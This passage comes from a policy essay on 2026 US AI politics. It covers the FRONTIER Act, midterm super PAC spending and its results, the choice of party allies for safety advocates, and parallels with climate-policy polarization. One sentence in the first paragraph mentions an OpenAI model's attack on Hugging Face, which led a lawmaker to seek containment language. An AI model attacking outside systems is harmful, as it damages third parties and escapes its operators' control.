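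The sponsors tried again with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It kept the audits but narrowed the preemption. In August, after an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing such models and asked for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This is how politicians should respond to new evidence under the scenario account, although Subramanyam already supported the bill.

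### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

While Congress argued, both sides raised money to change its membership. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. The new groups followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened politicians by helping to defeat a few of the industry's critics. Leicht predicted that copying Fairshake would be difficult. He argued that candidates lost nothing by giving in to it, because few voters or politicians had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, but that opposing AI companies could win votes.

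He was mostly right. Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by Tech Right super PACs and $44.4 million by safety and left-populist groups. Leading the Future, the investors' network, entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. It spent the most on Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent in South Carolina's Senate race called her "Data Center Darline." White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes cryptocurrency money and finds a similar pattern. By the morning after the election, the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided, and about 73% of the industries' spending in those races had gone to the losing side.

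Public First, the safety network that Anthropic helped fund, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Public First's own record suggests another explanation. The table covers the general-election candidates that Gage names as backed by Public First, Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future backed winners.

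| Source of support | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 6 lost |

Party alone predicts 15 of the 16 results. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat the safety network's candidate, the Republican Scott Singer. If voters had been choosing between views of AI regulation, Singer should have won. Sixteen races that campaign groups picked for their own reasons are not enough to show how much AI mattered, but they are poor evidence that the safety network's spending wins elections.

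The pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan, even though he had called in September for slowing AI development. Rogers lost. The group may have cared more about his party than his latest position, or it may not have believed him.

Primaries are a better test of AI money's influence because every candidate belongs to the same party. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Public First backed Alex Bores, a state legislator known for his work on AI safety, and Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favorite from the start. Leicht thinks neither network can make a convincing case that its money achieved anything there, except that the fight persuaded other politicians to avoid the subject. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs were changing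 tactics by late October as they faced opposition from both parties.

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could name several major factors, and the question didn't separate AI from disputes over data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption all hurt Republicans, but also that Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after promising an immediate halt to new data centers.

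The ballot measures are the clearest case of left and right voting together. Gage counts 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and voters voted against the industry in 40 of them. A voter who fears for the water supply and a neighbor who hates Big Tech can both vote for a ban without agreeing on anything else.

### Partners, words and tools

Party commitments restrict which partners an alliance can have. Leicht gives examples from the coming presidential primaries. A Republican who is open to AI safety might meet a donor who cares about it, but not one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about catastrophe but refuse help from any group with ties to AI companies. Such ties already divide the people who want stricter rules. Guardrails Alliance, a left-populist group, says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic," while Public First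 gets part of its funding from Anthropic.

Political commitments also affect which words people can use. Paxton asks for both "guardrails" and "light touch" regulation. A group of Christian ministers who urged Trump to be cautious about AI wrote that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups supported specific tests but disliked "more regulation," so this wording probably helps win conservative support. It becomes a problem if allies who agree on the words want different laws.

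Policy tools have party associations of their own. Private auditors should suit a Republican better than a new federal department would, which may be partly why Obernolte used them. But unions and consumer groups can see private auditors as a way for companies to choose their own inspectors. Business conservatives can respectably support preemption, though Democrats who depend on labor support can hardly mention it. A safety advocate who cares only about preventing catastrophe might accept either tool, but lose half of the allies needed to pass it.

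### Which party should safety advocates work with?

A busy year for AI bills seems likely under the new Democratic majorities. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Safety advocates disagree about how to use the opportunity.

Those who want to stay outside party politics can argue that Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a bill. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. A law with support in both parties is also less likely to be repealed after the next election. Public First tried to build such support by funding Democrats and Republicans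 through separate committees. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, but they might have lost anyway in a year like 2026.

Leicht wants many separate safety groups, each fluent in the language of one political camp, rather than a neutral movement. One reason is that when a few organizations represent all of AI safety, opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and turn every race they enter into a fight about AI. Separate groups would sometimes oppose each other's bills, which he welcomes because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. But legislators who would rather do nothing could then cite the disagreement among safety advocates as a reason not to act.

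One advantage of allying with the left is that Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote. Leicht rejects this alliance but fairly reports the argument for it, which is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and none of them can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. An advocate who offends those groups to please a few Republicans could end up with support from neither side. Democrats also sound eager. Greg Casar called the midterm results the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake."

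But the left's priorities may crowd out frontier safety, and a bill that voters associate with Sanders could lose the support of Republicans who agree with its contents. Enthusiasm doesn't guarantee a law either. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, compares the current moment to the years after 2016, when politicians were angry about social media but Congress never passed meaningful regulation. According to Newsroom America's summary of his argument, judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

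Working mainly on the right makes sense because Trump will be president until January 2029, and Republican politicians are the ones who need persuading. Most Republican voters already support safety tests. Conservatives may also need to hear the case from their own side. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals, and that Trump presents technology leaders as the good guys while Blackburn and Greene signal the opposite. On this view, a few trusted populists could make it acceptable for Republican voters to disagree with Trump about AI.

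Advocates who ally with the right must also choose between its technology investors and its populists. In *The Devil You Know*, which he wrote well before the midterms, Leicht recommended a deal with the investors that would trade preemption for frontier safety rules. He thought the investors at least understood the technology, whereas the populists' interest in safety was "incidental" and might not last once they were responsible for governing. He also thought the split was useful because, as long as both wings have influence, neither can impose its policy, and outsiders can sometimes use one to stop the other.

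The investors have since lost their competitive races, and the administration they supported has forced an AI model off the market. They now have less to offer but may be more willing to bargain. The populists' position has improved because they have voters, while the investors mostly have money. But populists who want to keep AI away from children and out of the countryside may not have thought about how to audit a frontier model.

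Democrats alone could probably stop preemption until 2029, but they would need Trump's signature and help from a few Republican senators to pass a law. Republicans alone would have to get a bill past Democratic committee chairs. A federal law in 2027 therefore needs supporters from both parties, though they can have different reasons and work through different organizations. The outline from Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy has an advantage over Obernolte and Trahan's draft because its federal floor lets both sponsors' states keep their powers, so neither sponsor has to give up a core belief. But AI companies would gain much less from it, and they have shown that they can help block a bill.

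Advocates may not have long to get an AI law passed. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time is between the midterms and the presidential primaries, because after that, candidates will gain more from fighting about AI than from settling it. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Such a law would make ARI's decision to reject the June draft look wise, but if the effort fails, the country will have gone without the draft's audits and gained nothing in return.

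### Is AI following climate change?

Safety advocates who fear polarization often cite climate change as a warning. They usually say that both parties once cared about it, then Democrats adopted it as their cause and Republicans turned against it. This is roughly right, but some details of the history don't support the advice people draw from it.

In 1988, George H. W. Bush campaigned on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. As president he signed the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which both parties voted for in large numbers. The amendments cut acid rain by letting power plants trade pollution permits. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty without a recorded vote against it. As late as the 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to think that the effects of global warming had begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 points.

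The trouble over climate policy started when the remedies became expensive. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or require nothing of developing countries. The vote resembles the 99 to 1 vote on the AI moratorium. Senators who wanted a better treaty and those who wanted none could both support the 1997 resolution, so it showed almost nothing about what they would accept. Al Gore helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol that December, but the Senate never voted on it.

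Climate advocates sought Republican support. John McCain, a Republican, sponsored a bill with the Democrat Joe Lieberman to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, which failed in the Senate in 2003 by 43 votes to 55. The policy was market-based and had a conservative history, and McCain still supported it when he ran for president in 2008. But only eight Republicans voted for a larger version when the House passed it in 2009, and the Senate never took it up. Robert Inglis, the Republican congressman who had once dismissed climate change because of Gore, changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax and lost his primary in 2010.

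Bipartisan sponsors and conservative policy tools didn't prevent polarization. But Congress passed the 1990 amendments while the parties still agreed, and they remained law long after that agreement ended. For AI, this is a better argument for passing something soon than for keeping every campaign strictly neutral. It supports Leicht's position in the dispute over the June draft, since the safety groups were betting that time would help them. The midterms support the safety groups' position, at least for now.

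AI also differs from climate change in ways that could slow polarization. Oil and coal companies mostly opposed limits on emissions, and many of their workers lived in Republican states. AI companies are divided about regulation, their headquarters are mostly in California, and voters in Republican areas are rejecting their data centers. Republican populists have long quarreled with Big Tech, but had no particular quarrel with oil companies. A Republican president has already accepted government review of frontier models, whereas George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol soon after taking office.

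Other signs suggest that AI could become more partisan. If the polls from 2025 and 2026 are comparable, the partisan gap in concern about AI is growing at least as fast as the gap on climate change did between the late 1990s and 2008. The Democrats' most visible AI proposals are now a ban on superintelligence and a halt to data centers. These could make Republicans more skeptical of AI's risks, as the carbon tax made them more skeptical of climate change in Campbell and Kay's experiment. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes an analyst who was watching for a politician to use AI to dominate a party, as Trump did with trade. The trade precedent suggests that this could happen within a single campaign.

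Republican senators who consider voting for an AI bill in 2027 will have to think about their primaries, as Inglis should have. Trump's signature on the bill could probably protect them in a primary, but a Democratic cosponsor can't.
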